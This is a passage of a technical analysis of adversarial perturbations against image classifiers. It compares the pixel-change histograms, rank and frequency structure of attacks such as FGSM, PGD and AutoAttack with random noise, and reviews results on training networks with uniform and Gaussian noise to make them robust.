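The independence assumption matters because the attack computes the gradient at x + η rather than at x, so the gradient's signs may depend on η. If every gradient sign matched the sign of its starting value, all values would end at the bounds, and if every sign were opposite, only 25% would. Real networks should fall between these extremes, and a measured share below the 62.5% expected under independence would suggest that the loss bends downward away from the image.

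De Jorge and colleagues also propose a variant, N-FGSM, with a very different histogram. It draws noise from a box twice as wide, from −2ε to 2ε, adds a full FGSM step of ε and does not clip to the epsilon ball. Under the same assumption, half the values are spread evenly inside [−ε, ε] and the other half form lower shoulders that reach out to ±3ε. The root mean square is 1.53ε, and there are no spikes at all, even though every pixel value has moved the full ε along the sign of its gradient. By contrast, de Jorge and colleagues measured that clipping in the RS-FGSM manner removes part of the gradient step and brings the perturbation closer to plain noise. Spikes at ±ε are thus not a reliable sign of how much gradient information a perturbation holds. (How well networks trained on either method resist attacks is a separate matter, which depends on more than the histogram.)

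### Why attacks on the box end at its corners

A corner of the box is a perturbation that changes every pixel value by exactly −ε or +ε. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) use linear programming, the theory of maximising a linear function under linear inequalities, to explain why attacks tend to produce corners. FGSM maximises Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ over the box once, where g is the gradient at the original image. This is a linear program, and a bounded linear program always has a solution at a corner of the allowed set. The corner is the only solution unless some gᵢ is zero, in which case the value of δᵢ doesn't affect the sum. Moon and colleagues interpret PGD as solving a sequence of such programs, with a new gradient each time.

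The argument identifies the corner each step moves toward, but that corner can change between steps because the loss of a deep network is not linear. If the attack settles at a local maximum of a smooth loss over the box, any value strictly between the bounds must have a gradient of exactly zero, since otherwise moving it slightly would raise the loss. With 3,072 values, it would be surprising if many of these gradients were zero at the same point.

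The argument that the loss peaks at corners is even stronger for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The logits of such a network are linear within each of many small regions of input space, and the cross-entropy of linear logits is convex. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. A strict maximum with some values inside the bounds can therefore occur only on a border between regions, where some unit switches on or off. PGD with a fixed step can't settle on such a border. It steps across, the gradient reverses, and it steps back, so some interior values in a PGD histogram are probably still oscillating when the attack stops.

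Projection also tends to keep values at their bounds during the attack. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes PGD as usually moving along the boundary of the ball once it gets there. For the box, a value at its bound stays there as long as its gradient points outward, while the other values continue to move.

### What researchers have measured

Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 images, against an adversarially trained wide residual network at ε = 8/255. Their histogram shows most perturbation values at the two bounds. They report similar results for ImageNet but give no percentages for either dataset.

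Their black-box attack tests the idea further by searching only among corners. With up to 20,000 queries per image and no gradients, it fooled the same CIFAR-10 network on 48.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for 20 steps of PGD. On an ordinary ImageNet network at ε = 0.05, it succeeded on 98.5% of images and PGD on 99.9%. An attacker therefore loses little by searching only corners. This doesn't show that an attack free to stop anywhere ends at a corner, but papers tend to conflate the two claims. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022), for example, considers only corners because strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole budget. But a perturbation uses its whole ℓ∞ budget as soon as one of its values reaches ε, so it need not be at a corner.

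*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed numbers, based on the sizes of pixel changes in 1,000 successful AutoAttack examples at ε = 4/255. On CIFAR-10, 70.43% of values were at ±ε, compared with 42.23% on ImageNet. The paper presents 70.43% as a result about ℓ∞ attacks in general, but it holds only for CIFAR-10, and the average over the two datasets is 56.33%. The paper does not specify which network was used for the count. In its other experiments, the undefended targets are a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and three architectures for ImageNet.

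At this ε, rounded changes below the maximum can have only four sizes, from 0 to 3/255. Each size accounts for between 6% and 9% of the CIFAR-10 values and between 12% and 19% of the ImageNet values. The sizes appear to be listed in descending order. If so, 8.57% of the CIFAR-10 values and 13.2% of the ImageNet values are exactly zero. This would produce a small spike at zero in a signed histogram, because every other size is split between a positive and a negative value. Zero gradients and clipped pixels would both contribute to the spike.

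Wang and colleagues don't investigate why ImageNet has so many more interior values. AutoAttack's versions of PGD reduce their step size as they run, so values that change direction late may not reach a bound before the attack ends. Gradient signs may also be less stable on the larger images. In either case, Moon and colleagues' description of perturbations at the corners applies to a converged attack, and attacks used in practice may stop well before they converge.

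The table compares the derived histograms with these measurements.

| Source of perturbations | Values at ±ε | Remaining values | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | none | even between −ε and ε | 0.58ε |
| FGSM | all | none | 1.00ε |
| RS-FGSM | 62.5% | sizes even between 0.25ε and ε | 0.89ε |
| N-FGSM | none | half inside the box, half beyond it, up to 3ε | 1.53ε |
| AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 6–9% at each smaller size | 0.88ε |
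| AutoAttack, ImageNet | 42.2% | 12–19% at each smaller size | about 0.75ε |

On CIFAR-10, the much more expensive AutoAttack produces changes of almost the same typical size as a single gradient step from a random start.

Cha, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *NCIS*, measured two other properties of attack perturbations, their mean and their skewness, or asymmetry. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with ten steps of PGD at each of five values of ε from 1/255 to 16/255, and cut 100 small patches from every perturbation. Within the patches, the changes averaged close to zero and were roughly symmetric. Uniform noise also has zero mean and zero skewness, so these two statistics do little to distinguish an attack from noise. Kurtosis, the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance, would distinguish them better, since it is 1.8 for uniform noise and 1 for a histogram with two equal spikes.

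The same experiment must have mixed histograms of quite different shapes, because Cha and colleagues used a step of 1.6/255 for every ε. At ε = 1/255, the first step from the unchanged image overshoots the bound, so nearly every value starts in one of the spikes at ±ε. At ε = 16/255, ten steps add up to exactly ε, so a value reaches the bound only if all ten gradients have the same sign. If one has the opposite sign, the value ends at 12.8/255.

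### The same weakness can produce different histograms

A histogram's shape also depends on the attack's search procedure, as Wang and colleagues' own attack, GreedyPixel, shows. It goes through an image pixel by pixel, tries all eight combinations of ±ε in the three colours, keeps the best one if it helps and stops once the predicted label changes. With full access to an undefended wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on every test image at ε = 4/255, after an average of 1,510 queries. At eight queries per pixel, it visited about 190 of the 1,024 pixels on average, so more than 80% of all changes were exactly zero. AutoAttack also succeeded on every image against this network at the same ε, but it moved most values to the bounds if its histogram there resembled the one in the table.

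Liang, Liang and colleagues offer a likely explanation in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*. The usual ε is much larger than the smallest perturbation that would change the label, so many perturbations in the ball succeed, and the algorithm determines which one the attacker gets. They found that the loss function matters too. With one general-purpose solver, perturbations that maximised the cross-entropy had more values near zero than those that maximised the margin, the amount by which the highest wrong logit exceeds the correct one.

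*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), an early paper on detection, concluded that one can't assume that perturbations follow a particular distribution. A histogram copied for training therefore describes one attack with one set of settings, and an attacker who uses another method may make changes that are rare in that histogram.

### ℓ2 and sparse attacks

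An ℓ2 attack sets no separate limit on the change to each pixel, so the changes don't cluster at a limit. To first order, the worst ℓ2 perturbation is a multiple of the gradient, so its histogram is a rescaled histogram of the gradient's entries. Most image gradients have many small entries and a few large ones, so the perturbation does too.

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two standard ℓ2 methods, search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection* (2020) describes how DeepFool treats the class boundaries as flat in each iteration and projects the image onto the nearest one. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so each step is proportional to the difference between two logit gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the perturbation's squared length plus a penalty for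 failing to fool the network. At the minimum, the gradients of these two terms cancel, so the perturbation is proportional to the gradient of the penalty at the perturbed image.

Measured histograms of pixel changes for these two attacks are hard to find. The nearest evidence is from Liang and colleagues, who plotted the sizes of changes for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on one ImageNet photograph of a fish, using AutoAttack's version of PGD, FAB and the general-purpose solver. They describe ℓ∞ perturbations as dense, with changes of comparable size, and ℓ2 perturbations as dense, with sizes that follow a power law. One photograph is weak evidence for a shape, but they also computed the ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂ on 500 images, and it shifted upward from ℓ1 to ℓ2 to ℓ∞ attacks, as expected if the changes became more even.

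The CIFAR-10 attacks by Sutton and colleagues, which followed the raw gradient, allow a rough check of the ℓ2 shape. Their ratios were 31 to 35, well below the 44 expected for a Gaussian and also below the 39 expected for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The perturbations must therefore have been more peaked, or heavier in the tails, than either distribution.

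Published norms give the width of a perturbation histogram but not its shape. On MNIST, *PDPGD* (2021) reports an average ℓ2 norm of 1.01 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.13 for DeepFool against an ordinary network. Over 784 pixels, these norms correspond to root mean square changes of about 0.036 and 0.040 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sparse attacks limit how many pixels change, so their histograms are almost entirely a spike at zero. In the same tests, the SparseFool attack changed about 12 pixels per digit and the sparsest attack about 7, which leaves roughly 98% to 99% of the values at exactly zero. The few changes can be large. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) suggests that, for this reason, Laplace noise imitates strong ℓ1 attacks better than Gaussian or uniform noise does. At equal variance, about 1.4% of Laplace values are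 more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% of Gaussian values and no uniform ones.

### Black and white pixels

Clipping to the valid range has only a modest effect on photographs, where few values are within ε of 0 or 1. On MNIST it can determine the whole histogram, since most pixels are exactly black and many of the rest are nearly white. A black pixel cannot get darker, so its change must lie between 0 and ε. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, reports that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have values of ±ε everywhere. Its search accounts for clipping by restricting each pixel value x to either max(0, x − ε) or min(1, x + ε).

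Suppose that 80% of the pixels in a digit are black, 10% white and 10% mid-grey, and that positive and negative gradients are equally common everywhere. After clipping, FGSM leaves 45% of pixels unchanged, raises 45% by ε and lowers only 10% by ε. The histogram has three spikes instead of two and a mean of +0.35ε, so the zero mean and symmetry that Cha and colleagues found on ImageNet would not carry over. Clipping changes uniform noise in the same way, leaving 45% of its values at zero, with a high plateau on the positive side and a low one on the negative side. Drawing perturbations from an MNIST histogram without regard to the image would produce many impossible changes, such as darkening a black pixel, and clipping would turn these into more zeros.

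*Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection* notes that DeepFool, an ℓ2 attack, can produce pixel values outside the valid range, whereas SparseFool clips them. A DeepFool histogram may therefore include changes that no image file could store. The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack avoids this problem with a change of variable, as *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (2021) explains. It usually writes each pixel value as v = ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises over w, which can be any real number. Since dv/dw = 2v(1 − v), the gradient with respect to w is close to zero for nearly black and nearly white pixels. These pixels change slowly at first, so an attack that stops early will have an extra concentration of MNIST perturbation values near zero.

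### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Perturbations may have more values at the bounds when the attacked network has been adversarially trained. If the loss is nearly linear across the box, gradient signs hardly change between PGD steps, so each value moves straight to a bound. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image for several training methods. It was close to linear for a network trained with N-FGSM, but strongly curved for one whose FGSM training had failed and left it vulnerable to PGD. A PGD attack on the second network should reverse direction more often and leave more values between the bounds.

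These measurements cannot show whether adversarially training the attacked network changes the histogram's shape. Moon and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, while Wang and colleagues probably attacked undefended ones, but the two studies also used different attacks, values of ε and attack durations. A fair comparison would run one attack with fixed settings on both kinds of network, and neither paper does this.

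The difference in width is easier to see for attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. Against an MNIST network with ℓ∞ adversarial training, *PDPGD* reports an average ℓ2 length of 2.08 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, about twice its length against the ordinary network, and 5.03 for DeepFool, more than four times its length. Part of this increase reflects the attacks and not the network, because the strongest method in the comparison needed a length of only 1.06, compared with 0.98 against the ordinary network. SparseFool is a more extreme case, since it changed 249 pixels per digit on the adversarially trained network and 12 on the ordinary one, while the best sparse attack needed fewer than 4.

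## What matching a histogram does and does not reproduce

A sampler copies a perturbation histogram by drawing each of an image's 3,072 pixel changes independently, with the frequencies that the attack produced. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) used such noise to probe classifiers, not to train them. It pooled the pixel changes from adversarial images, drew noise from the pool, added it to adversarial images and their originals, and recorded the resulting labels. This noise reproduces the distribution of the attack's pixel changes but places them at random, and nearly all of an attack's effect depends on their positions.

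### Four properties a sampler can copy

An attack perturbation has a histogram of individual values and a spatial pattern, and it depends on the image and on the classifier's current weights. The table gives one way to reproduce each of these four properties.

| Property | How to draw a training perturbation | What the sampler needs |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | Draw every pixel change independently from the attack's histogram | One histogram |
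| Spatial pattern | Take a whole perturbation that the attack computed for some other image | A store of perturbations |
| Dependence on the image | Take a perturbation that the attack computed for this image on an earlier or different classifier | Stored perturbations for every image |
| Dependence on the current weights | Refit the distribution for this image as the classifier trains | New gradients throughout training |

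The sampler in each row also keeps the properties in the rows above it, but other combinations are possible. For example, a single perturbation, recomputed after every epoch and added to all images, would change with the weights but not with the image. Samplers lower in the table need more compute. One histogram can be used for a whole training run, while computing fresh gradients uses up part of the saving that makes sampling attractive.

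Noise of ±ε with random signs matches the ideal FGSM histogram exactly but has none of the other three properties. The MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which such noise barely helped against FGSM, therefore tested only the effect of matching the histogram.

### Shuffling the pixels of a PGD perturbation

Suppose someone takes a PGD perturbation δ for a CIFAR-10 image and moves its 3,072 values to new positions at random. The shuffled copy has exactly the same histogram, and so the same ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Over all possible shuffles, its inner product with the gradient g averages

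n · (mean of g) · (mean of δ)

and has a standard deviation of at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂/√(n − 1). The average is close to zero if the perturbation brightens about as much as it darkens, as Cha and colleagues found on ImageNet. The alignment of the shuffled copy then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.018, the same as for uniform noise. Half of all shuffles lower the loss, to first order.

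If the gradient is Gaussian-like, shuffling an FGSM perturbation reduces its alignment with the gradient from 0.80 to this chance level. A PGD perturbation may have lower alignment before shuffling, because its later steps follow gradients computed elsewhere in the box. But even the average cosine of 0.13 that Tramèr and colleagues found between one-step and multi-step perturbations is dozens of times the chance level for ImageNet images.

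The histogram records one direction, whether the perturbation brightens or darkens the image overall. On MNIST, clipping gives attack perturbations a positive mean, so a shuffled copy of the perturbation still brightens the digit. This brightening helps an attacker only if the loss changes with brightness.

Independent random signs change the loss by about ε‖g‖₂ in either direction. This is √3 times the effect of uniform noise from the same box, but only 1/44 of FGSM's effect for a Gaussian-like gradient. Copying the FGSM histogram perfectly therefore narrows the gap between noise and attack from a factor of 77 to 44. No other independent, zero-mean noise in the box can have a larger effect, since its root mean square can't exceed ε. Draws from the AutoAttack histogram for CIFAR-10, with a root mean square of 0.88ε, would have about 1.5 times the effect of uniform noise.

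Histograms are also a poor guide to the strength of real attacks. In *Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective*, Wang, Cornelius and colleagues (2020) removed the sign function from PGD, so that each value moves in proportion to its gradient, and used a very large step. From ten CIFAR-10 images, they report that one step of this attack leaves more values inside the bounds than one step of ordinary PGD with a step size of 8/255. Yet it was the stronger attack, reducing the accuracy of the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues to 56.8%, compared with 62.7% for ordinary PGD. After 20 steps, both attacks reduced accuracy to about 46%.

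### Flipping and shifting

Shuffling a perturbation destroys both its spatial pattern and its match to the image, whereas flipping it vertically destroys only the match. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used flipped perturbations as a control to test whether an attack misled people or merely degraded the picture. They computed targeted perturbations on ten ImageNet networks together, for example to make a network mistake a cat for a dog. The limit was ε = 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

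On two networks that had played no part in computing the perturbations, the attack produced the intended label for 57% to 89% of images, depending on the network and the classes. The flipped perturbations did so for at most 1.5%. Accuracy was between 6% and 17% under the attack and between 85% and 95% under the flipped version. Even on the ten attacked networks, flipped perturbations succeeded on at most 5% of images. (The unflipped ones succeeded on all of them, but only because Elsayed and colleagues had discarded the rest.)

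Shifting a perturbation sideways or upwards has a similar effect. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) attacked 256 images from ten groups of ImageNet classes, then shifted each perturbation, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the opposite edge. This keeps the histogram identical and the pattern almost intact. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the perturbations produced the target label about 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes.

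Both experiments test attacks on networks that were already trained, so they don't measure how useful flipped or shifted perturbations are for training. But a perturbation that hardly affects the classifier adds little error for training to correct.

### Variance matters more than the histogram's shape

The second-order term that uniform noise adds to the average loss has a counterpart for any independent, zero-mean noise. Let Lᵢᵢ be the second derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value i. If the pixel changes are independent and have a symmetric histogram with variance v, then

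E[L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + (v/2) Σᵢ Lᵢᵢ

The mixed second-order terms vanish because the changes are independent, and the third-order terms vanish because the histogram is symmetric. The histogram enters only through v.

Uniform noise on [−ε, ε] has variance v = ε²/3, while random signs have v = ε², so random signs raise the average loss by three times as much. Uniform noise of radius √3ε, which is about 13.9/255 for ε = 8/255, also has variance ε². To second order, training on random signs of ±8/255 should therefore have about the same effect as training on uniform noise up to ±13.9/255 or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. The wider noise leaves the epsilon ball, but training perturbations don't have to stay inside the ball used for testing.

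The histogram's shape first appears in the fourth-order term,

(v²/24) · (κ Σᵢ Lᵢᵢᵢᵢ + 3 Σ_{i≠j} Lᵢᵢⱼⱼ)

where κ is the kurtosis, equal to 1 for random signs, 1.8 for uniform noise and 3 for Gaussian noise. Kurtosis multiplies only 3,072 derivatives, one for each pixel value. The other sum has about 9.4 million terms and depends on the variance alone. Shape can therefore matter much only if the loss curves far more sharply along single pixel values than along combinations of them.

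A second argument applies even when the loss isn't smooth. The first layer of a typical image network computes weighted sums of 27 values, from windows of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. If the changes to those values are independent, the noise in each sum is closer to a normal distribution than the individual changes are, and its width depends on v. With equal weights, the noise in each sum has a kurtosis of 2.93 for random signs and 2.96 for uniform noise, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, so the later layers receive almost the same noise in either case. The argument is weaker for a filter that puts most of its weight on one or two values.

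### Where this breaks down

Large noise makes the higher-order terms count for more, since doubling ε multiplies the second-order term by 4 and the fourth-order term by 16.

Kinks and thresholds cause a different problem, because derivatives at the image give no information about a kink or threshold some distance away. Suppose an MNIST network rounds every pixel to black or white at 0.5, which is close to the explanation Ford and colleagues give for robustness on that dataset. Noise of ±0.3 never pushes a pixel across the threshold, so it would not affect the network. Uniform noise with the same variance reaches ±0.52 and pushes about 2% of black pixels over the threshold, while Gaussian noise with that variance pushes about 5% over.

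*PixelDefend* (2017) describes a more extreme threshold. A CIFAR-10 network had 92.0% accuracy on clean images and 87.3% under random perturbations with ε = 8/255. The paper then considers a hypothetical classifier that uses this network but answers at random whenever a generative model's estimate of how natural the image is falls too low. It calculates that this classifier would have 90.6% accuracy on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. Second derivatives measured at a typical clean image would not reveal this drop.

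Clipping to the valid pixel range breaks the assumption of zero mean. After clipping, random signs brighten a black pixel by 0.50ε on average, uniform noise of radius √3ε by 0.43ε, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε by 0.40ε. The histogram's shape therefore affects the first-order term. This effect matters mainly on MNIST.

### A fair test of histogram matching

Uniform noise and noise drawn from an attack's histogram differ in variance as well as shape when both use the same ε. If the attack noise does better, the most likely reason is that it is stronger. A fair test would include uniform noise with the same variance as the attack noise. To match the AutoAttack histogram on CIFAR-10, the uniform noise would need a radius of about 1.5ε.

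In the MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, the random signs had three times the variance of the uniform noise before clipping. A third network, trained on uniform noise of radius 0.43 to match that variance, could have shown whether the random signs' advantage of four percentage points came from the two spikes in their histogram or from the strength of the noise, though clipping would have made the result less clear. De Jorge and colleagues did match variances when they compared Gaussian with uniform noise in N-FGSM.

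### Rank and frequency

A sampler could also copy some of the structure that a histogram omits. Rank is one summary of that structure. Each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 perturbation is a 32 × 32 matrix, which can be written as a sum of at most 32 patterns, each the product of a column and a row of numbers. The singular values give the strengths of these patterns. A matrix is approximately low-rank if a few patterns account for most of it.

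In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) report that PGD perturbations are often approximately low-rank. They attacked 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that PGD mainly changed part of each image's range of singular values. This evidence is indirect because they measured the singular values of the image, not those of the perturbation. Random noise also tends to change an image's small singular values proportionally more than its large ones.

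The experiments with a restricted attack are more convincing. The attack limits each channel of the perturbation to 10% of the maximum rank, or about three patterns for CIFAR-10. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an ordinary network kept its original prediction on 8% of CIFAR-10 images under this attack and on 1.8% under unrestricted PGD. At half the maximum rank, the figure was 1.7%. Cutting a finished PGD perturbation down to the same rank gave essentially the same results, so a few patterns produce most of the attack's effect. In independent noise, the three strongest patterns account for only about 30% of the squared length.

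Another summary is the frequency spectrum, which shows how much of a perturbation is broad, smooth variation (low frequencies) and how much is fine detail (high frequencies). Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the spectra of successful PGD perturbations. Against an ordinary network, all frequencies were about equally strong. Independent noise also has a flat spectrum, so for such a network, copying the average spectrum would gain nothing over copying only the histogram. The average can be flat even if the perturbations have low rank, because each one can consist of a few patterns that differ from image to image.

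Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, much like natural photographs. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found more generally that an attack's spectrum closely resembles the frequencies the attacked network is sensitive to. PGD perturbations were concentrated in the middle frequencies when training had made networks sensitive to them. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) likewise reports that the frequencies differ between datasets and architectures.

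The spectrum therefore depends partly on the network's weights, so a copy of it can become outdated during training. Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies. Noise with a spectrum copied from an attack on the untrained or ordinarily trained network would then have much of its strength at high frequencies, where the new network is least vulnerable.

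Yin and colleagues also tried matching a spectrum directly, for fog rather than an attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise that had fog's typical strength at each frequency, with the actual amounts drawn independently at random. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on lightly fogged images and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest fog. They tentatively suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because natural images are concentrated there.

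Rank and spectrum also do not explain why an attack works on a particular image. Flipping a perturbation vertically or shifting it with wrap-around leaves every singular value unchanged. The shift also leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged, and the flip only mirrors the diagonal ones. Elsayed and colleagues flipped perturbations, and Park and colleagues shifted them. In both cases, the perturbations kept their histogram, rank and spectrum but lost nearly all of their targeted effect.

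### Universal perturbations

A single fixed perturbation, called a universal perturbation, can change a classifier's label for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations* by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that moved the image across the decision boundary, then projected the result back into the epsilon ball. With 10,000 ImageNet images and ε = 10/255, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network.

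They also compared several perturbations of equal ℓ2 length on one ImageNet network. To build a subspace, they computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images and kept the 100 directions that these perturbations shared most strongly.

| Perturbation | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 10% |
| Random direction within the 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
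| Universal perturbation | 85% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the random draw from the subspace on images that were not used to build it, so the draw uses no information about the image it perturbs. Its advantage comes from gradient directions that different images share. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, so a random direction has a typical alignment of 0.0026 with any gradient. If all gradients lay within the same 100 dimensions, a random draw from those dimensions would have a typical alignment of 0.1. Real gradients lie only partly within those dimensions, but even a modest overlap would give much better alignment than a random direction in the full pixel space.

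Random perturbations drawn from a small set of shared directions vary widely in how often they fool a network. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) chose directions by how the decision boundary curves near many images. Random draws from a small subspace of these directions fooled a small CIFAR-10 network on nearly 85% of images, at a fifth of the length at which ordinary random noise fools it on most images. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) drew from the five strongest shared directions and obtained an average fooling rate of 36% in one setting but 1.7% in another, where the perturbations for different images had much less in common.

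A perturbation works across images only if its structure is shared between them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for one randomly chosen image was far less effective on other images than a universal perturbation of equal length. A sampler that reuses whole perturbations from other images would therefore reproduce a realistic spatial pattern, but not most of the universal perturbation's effect.

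Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations also differ in kind from those made for a single image. They contain patches that people can recognise as parts of the target class, such as a bird's head, and they keep some of their effect when shifted, but they carry less information about the classes. To measure this, Park and colleagues gave each image a random label and added a perturbation targeted at that label, so that only the perturbation linked the two. A network trained on these images reached 74.5% accuracy on normal test images when each perturbation was made for its own image, 34.3% when 16 images shared a perturbation, and 23.2% when the perturbations were universal. Chance would be 10%. Much of what an attack exploits therefore differs from one image to the next, and a sampler that ignores the image can't reproduce it.

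Universal perturbations also depend on the weights, though they transfer to some extent. Those that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on one ImageNet architecture changed between 39% and 74% of labels on another. Training against universal perturbations had a limited effect. They trained a network for five more epochs, adding one of ten precomputed perturbations to half of the images on average. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before retraining. They then computed ten more perturbations and trained for another five epochs, after which a new one changed 80.0%.

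## Training on uniform and Gaussian noise

Random noise is the baseline for judging attack-derived distributions. Training on it should add little robustness in high dimensions, because random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. However, *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*, by Chernyak, Raj, Hazan and Keshet, reports that networks trained on uniform noise resist PGD about as well as adversarially trained ones. If that is right, there is much less to gain from training on noise that imitates attacks.

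### Ten fixed perturbations per image

Chernyak and colleagues draw K perturbations δ₁, …, δ_K for every training image before training starts, then minimise

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σⱼ L(θ, x + δⱼ, y)

where j runs from 1 to K. The perturbations never change, so the method amounts to ordinary training on a larger set of images. With K = 10, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 become 500,000. The noise is uniform between −16/255 and 16/255, twice the ε of the attacks used for testing. They trained a wide residual network for 700 epochs and repeated each experiment with five independent sets of perturbations.

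The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for an ordinary network and for networks trained with one, five or ten constant perturbations per image. PGD-20 and PGD-100 are attacks with 20 and 100 steps of size 2/255, and all attacks use ε = 8/255. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five networks.

| Attack | Ordinary | One | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.79% | 90.00 ± 0.23% | 90.01 ± 1.13% | 91.56 ± 0.51% |
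| FGSM | 46.38% | 50.69 ± 3.13% | 57.84 ± 6.50% | 64.09 ± 2.66% |
| PGD-20 | 0.30% | 16.13 ± 4.96% | 30.84 ± 5.05% | 46.41 ± 8.00% |
| PGD-100 | 0.07% | 7.77 ± 3.00% | 21.77 ± 4.71% | 40.76 ± 11.16% |

Under PGD-100, going from one perturbation to five added 14 percentage points, and going from five to ten added another 19. The gains had not levelled off, and Chernyak and colleagues conclude that more perturbations would improve robustness further.

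Accuracy under attack also rose with the number of perturbations on two other datasets. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 8/255 rose from 20.89% with one perturbation to 57.10% with five and 67.80% with ten. With 20 perturbations, accuracy under PGD reached 80.32%. On MNIST, with noise up to ±0.3 and attacks at ε = 0.3, accuracy rose from 50.59% to 96.24% and then 99.49%.

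The best noise radius differed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, with one perturbation per image, noise of ±8/255 and ±16/255 gave similar accuracy on clean images and under FGSM, but ±16/255 gave higher accuracy under PGD. Noise of ±32/255 lowered clean accuracy without adding robustness. On SVHN, with ten perturbations per image, ±8/255 was the best of four radii both on clean images and under PGD, and ±32/255 made both worse. Anyone applying the method to a new dataset would therefore have to search for the radius.

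Using ten perturbations per image also removes the main attraction of noise, which is that it needs little computation. Each epoch takes ten times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with about eight times for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. Chernyak and colleagues acknowledge the longer training time and the large variation between networks as drawbacks.

### Constant and variable perturbations

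In most work on noise, researchers draw a new perturbation each time they show the network an image. Chernyak and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks on such variable perturbations, two with uniform noise of ±16/255 and two with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16/255. In each pair, one network trained only on noisy images and the other also trained on the originals.

| Variable noise | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-40 | PGD-100 |
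|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95.17% | 51.61% | 8.19% | 5.68% | 4.23% |
| Uniform, with originals | 95.70% | 62.53% | 19.71% | 5.68% | 4.23% |
| Gaussian | 96.11% | 58.41% | 2.78% | 1.56% | 0.57% |
| Gaussian, with originals | 95.00% | 62.00% | 25.54% | 22.39% | 20.30% |

Accuracy under PGD-100 was 4.23% after training with variable uniform noise alone, compared with 40.76% after training with ten constant perturbations from the same distribution. Chernyak and colleagues suggest this may be because the training loss fluctuates much more with variable perturbations, since the network almost never sees the same example twice.

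This explanation conflicts with their reason for using several perturbations. They aim to minimise the average loss over the noise distribution, and argue that using more perturbations helps by approximating this average better. But a network that trains on variable noise for 700 epochs sees 700 different perturbations of each image, which approximate the average far better than ten do. If a better approximation made the network robust, training on variable noise should work much better than training on ten perturbations.

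The flat-boundary formula from Ford and colleagues also suggests that variable noise should produce more robustness than constant noise. For uniform noise of ±16/255, if ten noisy copies of an image are classified correctly, the boundary is at least 0.023 away with 95% confidence. With 700 copies, it is at least 0.095 away. Both distances are far below the customary ℓ2 limit of 0.50, so neither kind of noise should produce much robustness.

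A simpler explanation is that the networks with ten constant perturbations process ten noisy copies of every image per epoch, while those with variable noise process one. If the number of epochs and the batch size were the same, as the general description of the experiments implies, the constant-noise networks received about ten times as many weight updates.

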